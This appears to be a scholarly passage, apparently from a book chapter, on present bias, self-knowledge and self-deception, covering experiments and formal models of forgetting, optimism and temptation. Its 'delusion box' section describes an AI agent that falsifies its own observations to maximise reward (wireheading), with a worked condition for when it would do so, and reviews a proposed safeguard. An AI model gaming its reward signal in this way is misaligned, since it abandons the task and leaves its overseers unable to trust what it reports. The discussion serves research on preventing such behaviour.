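If people in the same state at both times chose what they would really want, then hungry workers saw that they would want less junk food after lunch but underestimated how much less. Workers who had just eaten underestimated how much more they would want when hungry. The hungry workers' 56% is about two fifths of the way from 78% to 26%, and the 42% for those who had just eaten is about a third of the way from 26% to 78%. These fractions look like values of α, but they are only suggestive because they come from percentages of people, not utilities.

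Much of the other evidence compares different people. On a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), people who weren't on dialysis predicted that life on it would rate 0.39, while patients rated it 0.56. Patients might use the scale differently, but according to Loewenstein and colleagues, more precise scales widened the gap. Another study followed the same people over a year as they waited for a kidney transplant. Those who received one reported a worse life than they had predicted, and those who didn't reported a better one than they had predicted. Noise is an exception, because people expect to get used to it but often become more irritated.

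People's predictions of others' tastes may not accurately measure their mistakes about their own. In *An Experiment on Interpersonal Projection Bias*, tired participants underestimated how willing fresh workers would be to work, while participants guessing about tired workers greatly overestimated those workers' willingness. Workers also mispredicted their own future willingness, but probably by less.

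### Experiments with work and loans

To measure partial naivety, researchers need to know what people choose in advance, what they choose when the time comes, and what they predicted they would choose. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, collected all three. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, for an estimated β of 0.83. Augenblick and Rabin estimate from the predictions that participants understood at most 24 per cent of their present bias, which means they believed their β was at least about 0.96 (1 − 0.24 × 0.17). The experiment also showed projection bias, with an effect of 4 to 12 per cent.

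Participants in this experiment always received their money later, so Augenblick and Rabin had to assume that people are equally present-biased about money and effort. Cerrone et al. (2026) avoided this assumption in a three-day online experiment by paying everyone on the third day, so that effort and payment were both immediate for work done that day. They found no significant present bias for money. They estimated a β of 0.70 and a β̂ of 0.80 for effort, so participants seem to have understood about two thirds of their bias. When they applied Augenblick and Rabin's assumption to their own data, the estimates were 0.71 and 0.74, which would have made participants look more self-aware than they were.

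The results of the two experiments conflict on how well people know themselves. Participants in the second predicted their choices only one day ahead, which may be easier. The second experiment is also weaker evidence, since the difference between 0.70 and 0.80 isn't statistically significant. It used 80 participants, after the researchers excluded the 21 who most often violated basic requirements, such as doing at least as much work for higher pay.

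Estimates of β can reflect people's mistakes about their future tastes. Zhang (2021), in *Times Are Changing*, randomly varied the state people were in when they chose between work at different times, but kept the delays the same. The estimated time preference differed by up to 44 per cent depending on the state. Some apparent impatience may therefore be projection bias, or people wrongly assuming they will know no more later than they do now.

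Allcott and colleagues studied payday borrowers, who had more at stake and more practice. Payday loans are small loans due on the borrower's next payday. They typically cost 15 dollars per 100 dollars borrowed for two weeks, an annual rate of 391 per cent. In early 2019, customers at 41 of one lender's shops in Indiana estimated the probability that they would take out another payday loan within eight weeks. The researchers then checked a state database that records every such loan. The 1,205 borrowers in the main sample put the probability at 70 per cent on average, and 74 per cent of those in the control group borrowed again.

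Experience seems to make borrowers' predictions more accurate. Those who had taken out three or fewer loans in the past six months underestimated the probability that they would borrow again by 20 percentage points, whereas the rest were right on average. The researchers also surveyed 103 academics, regulators and other experts, who expected borrowers to be much more naive than they were. When told that about 70 per cent of borrowers would borrow again, the experts guessed that borrowers would predict only 40 per cent.

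Some borrowers also got an offer of 100 dollars if they took out no payday loans for eight weeks. On average, people predicted that this offer would lower their probability of borrowing by 20 points, from 70 per cent to 50. The actual reduction was 3.8 points. Experienced borrowers were no better at predicting this than inexperienced ones.

The amount borrowers would pay for the offer shows that they expected to have trouble controlling themselves. The offer is like a gift of 100 dollars combined with a 100-dollar rise in the price of borrowing. For someone who expects her probability of borrowing to fall from 0.7 to 0.5, the price rise costs about 100 × (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 60 dollars, so the offer should be worth about 40. Borrowers valued it at 52 on average, and the extra 12 dollars suggests that they wanted their future selves to borrow less. They were also averse to risk, since they valued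 an even chance of winning 100 dollars at only 42. Without a wish to change their behaviour, they should therefore have valued the offer at less than 40.

From these answers, Allcott and colleagues estimate an average β between 0.74 and 0.83 and an average β̂ between 0.76 and 0.87. Borrowers thus appear to be present-biased and to know it, which makes it odd that they overestimated the effect of 100 dollars by a factor of five.

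### Misreading one's own motives

Heidhues and colleagues suppose that a person who keeps doing something more often than she predicted explains this by changing her beliefs about almost anything except her motives. Their agent has a true objective, which determines what she does, and a believed objective, which she wrongly thinks determines it. In each period she observes a *shock*, a temporary reason to do more or less of something, and then acts. Afterwards she remembers the act but not the shock or how much she enjoyed the result. So she infers the shock by asking what would have led someone with her believed objective to act as she did.

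The following illustration uses made-up numbers. Each month a student decides how many hours to spend at parties. The shock is her impression of how enjoyable the parties will be that month, and it varies around a true average of 10. Since the impression isn't fully reliable, she averages it with her belief about how enjoyable parties usually are. Each hour also does 4 units of harm to her later work. She chooses

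hours = (shock + believed average enjoyment)/2 − β × 4

Her true β is 0.5, but she believes that it is 0.8.

Suppose she starts with the correct belief that average enjoyment is 10. She expects to spend 10 − 0.8 × 4 = 6.8 hours a month at parties, and actually spends 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8. Looking back at a month with 8 hours, she solves

8 = (shock + 10)/2 − 0.8 × 4

and concludes that the shock was 12.4. It was really 10. The same thing happens every month. Whatever the shock was, she later infers one that is 2.4 higher, because she needs extra enjoyment to account for hours that really came from impatience. Over time she comes to believe that parties are worth 12.4 on average.

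| | Believed average enjoyment | Hours she expects | Hours she spends, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 6.8 | 8 |
| In the long run | 12.4 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| If she knew her true β | 10 | 8 | 8 |

In the long run, she expects to spend 12.4 − 0.8 × 4 = 9.2 hours and actually spends (10 + 12.4)/2 − 0.5 × 4 = 9.2 hours, so nothing she remembers gives her a reason to change her mind.

Heidhues and colleagues call such a belief a *self-observation equilibrium*. In general, a belief is one if, when the agent both acts on it and uses it to interpret her past acts, it is also the best explanation of the shocks she infers. More formally, let f be the probability density of the shocks around their average. The belief θ̃ must be the value of z that maximises the average of

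log f(inferred shock − z)

where she infers the shocks from acts that she chose while believing θ̃. For harmful consumption of this kind, the equilibrium belief is

θ̃ = θ + (β̂ − β) × κ/(1 − l)

where θ is the true average enjoyment, κ is the harm, and l is the weight she gives to her belief about the average when she decides. In the illustration this is 10 + 0.3 × 4/0.5 = 12.4. Heidhues and colleagues prove that the agent's beliefs converge to this value.

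Her mistake makes her behave worse by every standard she has. Before the month begins, she would like to give the harm its full weight and spend 6 hours at parties. Her impatient self would choose 8 if she knew how enjoyable parties really were. She actually spends 9.2, more than either. If she were unsure about the harm instead of the enjoyment, she would come to underestimate the harm, much as a smoker may decide that smoking is less dangerous for him than for others. Heidhues and colleagues prove that a mistaken self-view always worsens behavior in this way when the shock and the underlying average affect the act in the same direction. An agent who acts differently from how she expected then finds reasons for what she did, and these move her further from what she wanted.

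The result can fail for decisions about timing. Suppose someone puts off work because she is impatient, and concludes that she is usually very busy. On an ordinary day she will think she has more time than usual, and may start work after all. In some versions of this example she behaves exactly as a patient person would, but in others her mistake leads her to do too much work early on.

The model also covers motives other than impatience. An employer may believe that he treats all applicants equally, while an unacknowledged dislike of one group influences whom he hires. To explain why he so often rejects its members, he concludes that they are less qualified, and this makes him discriminate more. On this account, telling him about his prejudice could improve his behaviour even if the prejudice remained.

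Heidhues and colleagues respond to the doubt that people forget their reasons so completely by saying that the agent may never have known them. The student might feel only that she wants to go out tonight, without knowing how much of that comes from impatience and how much from expecting a good party. In that case, she could even remember how much utility she got without finding anything that contradicts her view of herself.

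### Why correct prediction does not prove self-knowledge

Economists usually test for sophistication by comparing what people predict with what they do. The student passes this test because her predictions match her behavior exactly. If an economist also asks what she would pay in advance to spend slightly less time at parties, she will offer (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8 for each hour, because she believes that she will give the harm only 0.8 of its proper weight. The economist then shares her mistaken beliefs that her β is 0.8, that she knows it, and that she really enjoys parties at 12.4. Heidhues and colleagues call her condition *apparent sophistication*.

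They think it explains the payday borrowers better than real sophistication does. Assuming risk neutrality, the estimates are a β of 0.73 and a β̂ of 0.92 for inexperienced borrowers, and 0.86 for both among experienced borrowers. Borrowers who learned how impatient they were should have lowered β̂ towards 0.73. Instead, the measured β is higher among experienced borrowers, as it would be if they had found other explanations for their borrowing.

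Allcott and colleagues give two other explanations for the higher β. Borrowers may have understood their impatience all along and learned only how hard it is to repay. Or the most impatient may have found that loans served them badly and stopped borrowing, leaving more patient people in the experienced group. The experiment can't exclude either, because it didn't randomly assign borrowing experience.

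A change in incentives gives a better test. Suppose the harm from an hour of partying rises from 4 to 6. The student predicts that she will cut down from 9.2 hours to 12.4 − 0.8 × 6 = 7.6, but she actually cuts down to 11.2 − 0.5 × 6 = 8.2. Because she went out more than she expected, she decides that parties must be even better than she thought. Her belief about average enjoyment eventually rises to 13.6, and her hours go back up to 8.8. In this model, a health warning therefore has less effect in the long run than at first. In Becker and Murphy's theory of addiction, the long-run effect is larger because smoking less now reduces the desire to smoke later.

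Experienced payday borrowers also overestimated how much an incentive would change their behaviour, but by more than the theory easily explains. In this simple version of the model, the ratio of predicted to actual response is always β̂/β. For the student, who predicted a cut of 1.6 hours and made a cut of 1 hour, it is 0.8/0.5. For inexperienced borrowers, the estimated ratio is 0.92/0.73, or about 1.3, but the borrowers' predicted response to the 100 dollars was more than five times the actual one. The ratio could be larger in other versions of the model, but something else probably contributed. Allcott and colleagues suggest that many borrowers forgot about the offer. Borrowers claimed only 44 per cent of the 100-dollar gift cards they earned, compared with 76 per cent of the 10-dollar cards they received for taking part.

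The theory also implies that self-knowledge gained in one setting won't carry over to another. Someone who has learned that she can't keep to her present diet may still expect to keep to the next one, because she blames this diet's cravings rather than her own impatience. This would explain why people predict their own behavior well in some familiar settings and badly in most new ones. If they had learned their true β from years of experience, they should predict it reasonably well in new settings too.

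Responses to future prices can distinguish this account from rational addiction. In both theories, someone who consumed a lot in the past consumes more now. For Becker and Murphy, this is because past use changes what she enjoys, while for Heidhues and colleagues, it is because she takes her past use as evidence of what she enjoys. In the second theory, she learns nothing about her enjoyment from an announcement that prices will rise next year, so she has no reason to cut down before then. Heidhues and colleagues cite two studies that found a response to future prices and three that did not.

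A behaviourist could say that the applicant made no mistake, since her words always matched her choices. This reply works less well for the student, whose words match her choices only while her circumstances stay the same. Her wrong prediction about a new incentive is evidence of a mistake, even to a behaviourist. But the mistake may not be about her motives. She might have forgotten the incentive or misjudged how busy she would be.

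The theory also requires people to remember what they did, though not why they did it. Bakó, Ertl and Kiss (2026), in *Remembering past present biases*, found that present-biased participants recalled fewer of their earlier choices than time-consistent ones, and suggest that people may remember their choices as more virtuous than they were. If the student remembered 8 hours of partying as 6.8, she would have nothing to explain, so she would keep her correct belief about parties instead of coming to overrate them. She would also go on predicting 6.8 hours a month while spending 8.

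Heidhues and colleagues cite an experiment by Anastassia Fedyk in which the average participant understood other people's present bias almost perfectly and her own not at all. This gives some support to the assumption that the agent never revises her view of her own patience, which may seem the least plausible part of the theory. Such a person knows how impatient people usually are and has ample evidence about herself, so if she still thinks she is an exception, it may be because she wants to be one.

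## Why would an agent that maximises expected utility deceive itself?

*Self-deception* means forming or keeping a belief because one wants it to be true, against the evidence one has. For example, someone deceives herself if she believes she is unusually patient only because she wants that to be true. The student who came to overrate parties did not deceive herself in this sense, because she drew sensible conclusions from a mistaken view of her motives and needn't have wanted parties to be enjoyable.

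Self-deception is hard to explain in the standard theory, in which beliefs matter only because they guide choices. An agent who distorts her beliefs will sometimes choose the wrong act and seems to get nothing in return.

### Two paradoxes

Suppose an editor tells a novelist that the plot of her first chapters doesn't work, and a month later she sincerely says that the book is going well. If she deceived herself in the way that one person lies to another, she was both the liar and the victim. A liar believes one thing and gets the victim to believe the opposite, so the novelist must believe both that the book is in trouble and that it isn't. A lie also fails if the victim knows about it, so a plan to give herself a belief she knows is unwarranted should fail.

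In 1979 the psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim defined self-deception as holding two contradictory beliefs while being unaware of one of them, and having a motive for the unawareness. In their experiment, some people failed to recognise recordings of their own voices, although their skin responded as it did when they recognised them. Douglas and Gibbins later found a similar pattern with the voices of acquaintances, which people have little reason to deny hearing. The skin response therefore doesn't show a motive, and it is doubtful that it shows a belief.

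The philosopher Donald Davidson accepted that a self-deceiver holds contradictory beliefs, and explained how by dividing the mind. On his view, the novelist's belief that the book is in trouble makes her anxious, and the anxiety leads her to form the opposite belief. The first belief causes the second but isn't a reason for it. She also accepts that one should believe what all the evidence supports, but a boundary in her mind stops her from applying this principle to the belief it would overturn. If the parts of her mind were agents with their own plans, expected utility theory might apply to each of them, but it would no longer explain what the novelist does as a whole. Davidson didn't think of the parts that way, so the boundary mostly marks where her reasoning failed.

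Alfred Mele denies that self-deception usually needs either contradictory beliefs or an intention to deceive. The novelist wants the book to be good, so the editor's one kind sentence stands out to her and she reads his criticism as a matter of taste. She also shows the next draft to a friend who likes everything. Mele draws on a psychological theory according to which people demand less evidence for a belief if they would lose a lot by wrongly rejecting it. Suppose the novelist would lose 4 units of utility by giving up on a good book and 1 by trusting a bad one. If p is the probability that the book is good, trusting it has an expected loss of 1 − p and giving up on it has an expected loss of 4p, so she should trust it whenever p is above 0.2. Mele doesn't think she does this calculation, only that her desires and fears make her behave roughly as if she did. But the calculation only justifies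 acting as if the book were good, not becoming more confident that it is.

William Talbott thinks that a single, coherent self can deceive itself on purpose. If a novelist would be better off believing in her book whether or not it is good, she can raise her expected utility by biasing her attention, memory, search for evidence and reasoning. She only has to see that an honest inquiry might lead her to conclude that the book is bad; she doesn't have to believe it already. Talbott also asks why desires don't bias people all the time. A driver whose brakes have failed wants very much for them to work, but she doesn't persuade herself that they do. Talbott's explanation is that she is better off with the belief only if it is true. Mele can say much the same, since wrongly trusting the brakes would be extremely dangerous. He and Talbott still disagree about whether the novelist intends to bias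 her thinking. It is odd to say that she has an intention that she would sincerely deny and that would probably fail if she admitted it.

Kopylov and Noor (2009) observe in *Self-Deception and Choice* that these theories are hard to tell apart by what people do. Economists have mostly left open whether self-deception is intentional and asked what someone could gain from it.

### Hiding bad news from a later self

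Bénabou and Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, avoid the contradiction by placing the two beliefs at different times. An earlier self knows bad news that a later self may not know.

Suppose the novelist will decide next month whether to finish the book. Finishing it takes effort worth 4 units, and a successful book will later bring her 10. She is present-biased, with a β of 0.6 and a δ of 1. The editor writes only if he finds a serious problem. The book will succeed with probability 0.9 if he doesn't write and 0.5 if he does.

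This month, the effort and the reward are both in the future, so she wants to finish whenever 10p is more than 4, where p is the probability of success. Next month the effort will be immediate, so she will finish only if 0.6 × 10p is more than 4, which requires p to be above 2/3. If she remembers a critical letter that puts p at 0.5, the reward will feel like 0.6 × 5 = 3 units, and she will give up. This month she would still prefer to finish next month, because 5 is more than 4, so after reading the letter she has a reason to make herself forget it.

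Bénabou and Tirole suppose that she can lower the probability of having the news in mind when she decides, but not that she can erase a memory at will. She might put the letter in a drawer and avoid the drawer, spend more time with people who praise her, or look for reasons to think the editor has no taste.

The later self knows about these habits. When she can't recall a letter, she has to ask whether the editor never wrote or whether she has forgotten. If g is the probability that he doesn't write and h is the probability that she forgets a letter if he does, then by Bayes' rule

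P(no letter, given that she remembers none) = g / [g + (1 − g) × h]

Suppose she always forgets critical letters, so h is 1. She then learns nothing from not remembering one. If the editor sends one half the time, she puts her chance of success at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. The reward feels like 4.2, so she finishes the book. If he sends one 80 per cent of the time, she puts her chance at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. The reward feels like 3.48, so she gives up. Always forgetting gets her to finish only if critical letters come less than about 58 per cent of the time.

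The table gives the expected value of each policy before she knows whether he will write. Value is the benefit of the book minus the effort.

| Probability of a letter | She always remembers it | She always forgets it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 0 |

In the second row, forgetting doesn't help her after bad news, and it also keeps her from benefiting from good news. Even if the editor liked her chapters and kept quiet, she can't trust the silence. Bénabou and Tirole compare someone in this position to a ruler whose courtiers never dare to bring him bad news.

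She may be unable to stop forgetting even when it hurts her. Suppose that letters come 80 per cent of the time and that forgetting one takes 0.06 units of immediate effort. If her later self trusted her memory, she would forget, because forgetting a letter would get the book finished, which is worth 0.6 × (5 − 4) = 0.6 to her now. She wouldn't bother if her later self expected her always to forget, because forgetting would then achieve nothing. In the only equilibrium, she forgets 35 per cent of the letters, which makes her later self indifferent between finishing and giving up, and she finishes one time in ten when she remembers no letter. Her expected value is about 0.13, even before subtracting the effort of forgetting, compared with 1 if she were unable to forget.

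### Traps and overconfidence

Hiding bad news can also make the later self work when even the earlier self would want her to stop. Suppose letters come half the time, and finishing takes 4 units of effort with probability 0.2 and 5.3 units with probability 0.8. She learns which only when she has to decide.

If she usually remembers criticism, she can trust her memory when she recalls none. She then puts her chance of success at 0.9, and the reward feels like 5.4, so she finishes whether the effort is 4 or 5.3. But if she has hidden a critical letter, her true chance is only 0.5, and finishing gains 1 unit when the effort is 4 but loses 0.3 when it is 5.3. The effort is 4 with probability 0.2 and 5.3 with probability 0.8, so finishing yields 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.04 on average, and she shouldn't hide the letter.

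If she always forgets criticism, she puts her chance of success at 0.7 and finishes only when the effort is 4. Hiding a letter is then safe and gains her 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so she has a reason to keep hiding them. Both habits sustain themselves, but honesty is worth 1.98 to her on average and hiding bad news only 0.6. Bénabou and Tirole call a bad equilibrium like this a *self-trap*. In their general model, when forgetting takes no effort, people with little present bias remember everything and people with a strong present bias suppress all bad news. People in between can have either habit, or suppress some of the bad news.

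Many people can overrate themselves even if everyone reasons correctly. In an example from *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2001), two thirds of a population learn that they have low ability, and three quarters of these forget it. Half the population has then forgotten bad news, and another third never received any. These people can't tell which group they are in, so five sixths of the population rightly conclude that they are more likely than the average person to have high ability. If low ability means a 0.5 chance of success and high ability means 0.9, each of them estimates their chance at 0.66. The forgetful half overestimate themselves by 0.16 and the high-ability third underestimate themselves by 0.24, so the errors cancel out across the population.

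But if people overestimate themselves on average, they can't all be drawing the correct conclusions from what they remember. Bénabou and Tirole allow for this by multiplying h in Bayes' rule by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well someone understands her own forgetting. If the editor writes 80 per cent of the time and this number is 0.25, a novelist who always forgets will put the probability that he never wrote at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5. Her estimated chance of success is again 0.7, so she finishes the book. Someone who believed all her pleasant memories would find it much easier to deceive herself, but would have no protection against overconfidence.

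The model may not describe self-deception. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin imagines someone who writes the wrong date for an unpleasant meeting in her diary, expecting to forget the right one. She misses the meeting because she tricked herself, but when she reads the diary she has good evidence for the wrong date, so most people wouldn't call her self-deceived. The novelist is a better example of self-deception if she avoids the drawer because she half suspects what is in it, but then her beliefs are no longer neatly separated in time.

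She may also hide news about her own preferences from herself. Suppose starting a diet feels like 1 unit of effort today and the benefits feel like 3, but only if she keeps to it. She will start only if she thinks the probability of keeping to it is above 1/3. If her past diets suggest a lower probability, she may have a reason to forget them. A present-biased person could therefore have a motive for thinking she is more patient than she is. Heidhues and colleagues don't need to assume such a motive. But the belief may also lead her to start diets that she would be better off not starting.

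### Beliefs that are pleasant to hold

People also enjoy looking forward to good things. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, make this the sole reason for optimism. Their agent cares at every moment about the utility she expects in the future, so a hopeful belief makes her happier now. Her *optimal expectations* are the probabilities that maximise her average happiness over her life,

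W = E[(1/T) Σ Ê(U)]

where the sum runs over all T periods. Ê is the expectation by the beliefs she holds, which determines both her happiness at each moment and what she chooses. E uses the true probabilities, because these determine how often each outcome will actually occur.

A little optimism is almost always beneficial. Suppose someone chooses how much work x, between 0 and 1, to put into a project. Next year the project will bring 2x if it succeeds, but she will have lost x² by neglecting other things either way. The true probability of success is 0.5. If she believes it is b, she will choose x = b and look forward to a utility of 2b × b − b² = b². Her true expected utility is 2 × 0.5 × b − b² = b − b².

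| Belief in success | Utility she looks forward to | Utility she can really expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.51 | 0.2601 | 0.2499 |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Raising her belief from 0.5 to 0.51 increases her anticipation by 0.0101 and lowers what she can actually expect by only 0.0001, because small mistakes near the best choice do almost no harm. If the two periods count equally, as Brunnermeier and Parker assume, she should be certain of success in this example. If anticipation counts for only a quarter of the total, her best belief is 0.75.

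Under the theory, she must still regard impossible events as impossible, so she can't look forward to winning a lottery without buying a ticket. She should also be more accurate when mistakes would do her more harm. This would explain why people buy gambles with a small chance of a very large prize even though they lose money on average, since a small loss lets them dream about the prize. In a market where everyone has optimal expectations, identical investors may disagree. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, the true probability that an asset does well is 0.75. At the equilibrium price, 78 per cent of investors believe it is 0.82 and buy, while the rest believe it is 0.38 and bet against them. Both groups are equally happy on average.

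In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the agent hides the letter solely so that optimism will change how it acts, an effect that only does harm in Brunnermeier and Parker's model.

The paradox of intention doesn't arise for Brunnermeier and Parker's agent, because she never decides what to believe. They suggest that people start with optimistic beliefs by default and think harder when the stakes are high, without noticing that this happens. But the process that sets her beliefs has to respond to the true probabilities, which she doesn't know, so something in her must register information that she lacks. Davidson tried to explain roughly this with a boundary in the mind. The belief-setting process also maximises W, while the agent herself maximises expected utility under the beliefs it gives her.

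Some computer models break wishful thinking into three explicit steps. The agent works out which beliefs it would like to have, shifts its actual beliefs towards or away from them, and then chooses an act using the shifted beliefs. If the novelist's evidence supports 0.5 and she would like to believe 0.9, moving halfway takes her to 0.7. She then finishes the book, whether she wanted the belief for its comfort or for its effect on her work. Unlike Bénabou and Tirole's later self, she doesn't ask where her confidence came from. That makes the method easier to use and to overdo, since a shift of the same size could make her finish a book she ought to abandon.

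### Excuses for giving in to temptation

Kopylov and Noor study a person who argues herself into a situation where she will be tempted. They extend Gul and Pesendorfer's model, in which resisting temptation takes effort, to three stages. In the morning she decides which invitations to keep open, in the afternoon she picks one, and in the evening she decides what to drink. The drinks available at each place form a menu. Her morning preferences precede any temptation or self-deception and show what she expects of herself later.

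Two axioms distinguish self-deception from ordinary temptation.

- *Motivated self-deception.* She doesn't deceive herself into choosing a larger menu unless it changes what she will end up consuming. If she would drink moderately at a party that also offers spirits, the spirits give her no motive to talk herself out of a dinner where she can only drink moderately.
- *Rationalisable self-deception.* She never deceives herself into choosing a menu over a larger one that contains it and that she ranks at least as high in the morning. A bar might offer soft drinks and spirits, while a party at home offers both of these and wine. She may long for the bar because she would drink more there, but she can't find a respectable reason to prefer it.

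Together with standard axioms, these lead to a formula for how attractive a menu a looks in the afternoon:

V(a) = κ × U(a) + λ × max v(y)

U(a) is the menu's value in the morning, which already allows for the effort of resisting. The function v measures how tempting each drink y on the menu is, and κ ≥ λ > 0. She picks the menu with the highest U + V.

Suppose that in the morning she values an evening of no drinking at 10, moderate drinking at 8 and heavy drinking at 2. Suppose also that only heavy drinking tempts her, with v = 14. At the bar she can drink nothing or drink heavily. By Gul and Pesendorfer's formula she will drink heavily, so the bar is worth 2. The totals below are for κ = λ = 1.

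| | U | V | U + V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner with moderate drinking | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Bar | 2 | 2 + 14 = 16 | 18 |

She goes to the bar. In the morning she would therefore give up as much as 6 units to have only the dinner invitation.

A person tempted to drink could tell herself that she has the willpower not to, that she won't be tempted, or that life is short and she should enjoy it. Kopylov and Noor's axioms rule out the excuse about willpower. Their agent always relaxes her standards and may also ignore the temptation, but she never mispredicts what she will drink. So she deceives herself about what is worth wanting. In the afternoon she values heavy drinking more than her morning standards justify, which resembles Thoma's view that a tempted person misrepresents what she cares about. A mentalist would still want to know whether she has deceived herself or changed her mind, and we can't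 tell which from her choices of menu.

Kopylov and Noor allow for the excuse about willpower by weakening the first axiom and adding a term for the most virtuous option on the menu. In their model, a place that offers both salads and gambling is more dangerous than a casino, because the agent can tell herself she is going for the salad. This is one argument for laws that keep casinos in separate districts.

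### When a false belief can pay

In all these models, the agent violates an assumption behind Good's theorem. Suppose instead that an agent's utility depends only on what happens, and that her later self will choose by her present utilities. With accurate beliefs, her later self picks an act with the highest expected utility. A false belief can only make her pick a different act, and by definition no other act is better. So such an agent gains nothing from false beliefs, and hiding evidence from herself only discards free information.

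An agent can benefit from false beliefs if her utility depends on the beliefs themselves, as in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, or if her successive selves want different things, as the novelist's do. Without present bias, the novelist would finish the book even after a critical letter, so she would have no reason to forget the letter. Bénabou and Tirole also mention that a person may convince others more easily if she believes what she tells them. Her belief then affects the outcome through other people's choices as well as her own.

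A disagreement between selves can justify avoiding information as well as forgetting it. If the editor writes half the time, the novelist is better off never learning his opinion, because not knowing is worth 3 to her and knowing is worth 2.5. She should refuse a free report, and would even accept an immediate loss of up to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to avoid it. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain *self-handicapping*, as when people take a performance-impairing drug before an intelligence test. If they do badly, they can infer little about their ability from the result.

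The disagreement can also be about how strongly to react to information, rather than about effort. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (Benkert, Matysková and Starkov, 2025) studies a researcher who decides what to investigate and a decision-maker who acts on the results. If the researcher expects the decision-maker to overreact, he may choose to learn nothing, even though the tests are free. With a single unknown quantity and squared-error losses, this happens when the decision-maker reacts at least twice as strongly as the researcher would like. The researcher and the decision-maker can also be the same person at different times. Someone who knows that a slightly high reading on the scales will make her starve herself for a week may be better off not weighing herself. Benkert and colleagues find that such a person can benefit from being naive about how her preferences will change.

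Neither condition alone makes self-deception worthwhile. A pleasant belief may lead to serious mistakes, and a later self may be too suspicious to be fooled.

### The delusion box

An artificial agent that gets its utility from its observations can have a reason to falsify them. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that can use a *delusion box*, a device that can replace its observations with any the agent chooses. An agent that maximises a reward signal can set the box to show the highest reward at every step.

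Suppose the highest reward is 1 and that honest work earns an average of r. The agent thinks there is a probability P that the box exists. If it tries to use the box, its expected reward per step is at least P. If it doesn't, its expected reward is at most r × P + 1 − P, where the last part generously assumes that it would get the highest reward if there were no box. It should therefore use the box if

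P > r × P + 1 − P

If r = 0.6, the chess program's average reward for good play, P must be above 1/1.4, or about 0.71. An agent that explores can become almost certain that the box exists, and will then use it. Ring and Orseau argue that agents that seek a goal defined by their observations, or try to predict their observations correctly, will also use the box. An agent that seeks knowledge won't do so consistently, because it learns nothing from observations it has made up. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent could also use the box, since doing so doesn't require changing its utility function.

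Despite the name, the agent needn't be deluded, since it can know that the box is on and that it has stopped doing useful work. Brunnermeier and Parker's optimist gets pleasure from her hopes only as long as she believes them, whereas the reward signal is just as high when the agent knows it is fake. Researchers call this behaviour *wireheading*, after rats that neglected eating to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire.

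In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes defining utility by the state of the world to prevent self-deception. The agent learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, uses the model to estimate the state of the world, and calculates utility from that estimate. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, although he can't see or hear them. He wants them to be well, and a false impression that they were well would not fulfil that wish.

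In his main example, the world has three true-or-false variables. The agent sees two of them and gets utility for correctly guessing the third. One of the visible variables determines the hidden variable at the next step, and it departs from its usual pattern 1 per cent of the time. If the agent turns on the box for one step, it misses any such departure, so its next guess is right with probability 0.99 instead of 1. If it leaves the box on, its guesses get worse. The agent predicts this loss with the model it has already learned, so it leaves the box off.

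The agent wants accurate observations only because it needs them to act well. If the world always followed its usual pattern, the agent could learn the pattern and would then lose nothing by turning on the delusion box. The remedy also requires the designer to describe what matters in terms that will match something in the agent's learned model. For "John Smith is healthy", the agent has to identify both the man and his health. Hibbard shows by examples that agents of this kind can avoid the box, but he doesn't prove it for a broad class. A bad model also creates simpler dangers. In an example from *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, someone who models a pistol as a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

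Making an agent's utility depend only on outcomes, and not on her beliefs, removes one motive for self-deception but leaves another. Someone who cares only about whether her book is good gains nothing from a pleasant illusion about it. But if she is present-biased, she may still want her later self to have that illusion.

### Experiments on forgetting and avoiding news

The best evidence for motivated forgetting comes from experiments that measure beliefs both soon after feedback and much later. Zimmermann (2020) gave people an intelligence test and told them how they had done compared with some of the others. Good and bad news both changed their beliefs at first. A month later, the effect of the good news remained, but the effect of the bad news had largely faded, and people recalled the bad news less accurately. Rewarding people for accuracy reduced the bias. Bénabou and Tirole would expect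 all this if the reward makes forgetting more costly. Brunnermeier and Parker would expect it too, because optimism now costs money.

It is less clear that people discount bad news as soon as they hear it. Eil and Rao (2011) gave people information about how they ranked in intelligence and attractiveness. After good news, their beliefs changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but after bad news their new beliefs were almost uncorrelated with those the rule requires. Coutts (2019) did not replicate this pattern. He found similar departures from Bayes' rule whether the information concerned people's abilities, their money or something they had no stake in, so a wish to think well of oneself can't explain all of them.

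Two other findings have failed to replicate. Bénabou and Tirole cite research suggesting that depressed people judge themselves more realistically than others do, which fits their prediction that people who remember bad news will be accurate but unmotivated. Dev and colleagues (2022) tested 246 online workers and 134 students and found no link between symptoms of depression and either overconfidence or an exaggerated sense of control. Kouchaki and Gino (2016) reported that people's memories of their own unethical acts become less vivid over time than other memories. Stanley and colleagues (2018) repeated one of the studies, in which people imagined acting unethically, and found no such effect. Their result removes some of the support for the claim, though it doesn't show that people remember real misdeeds well.

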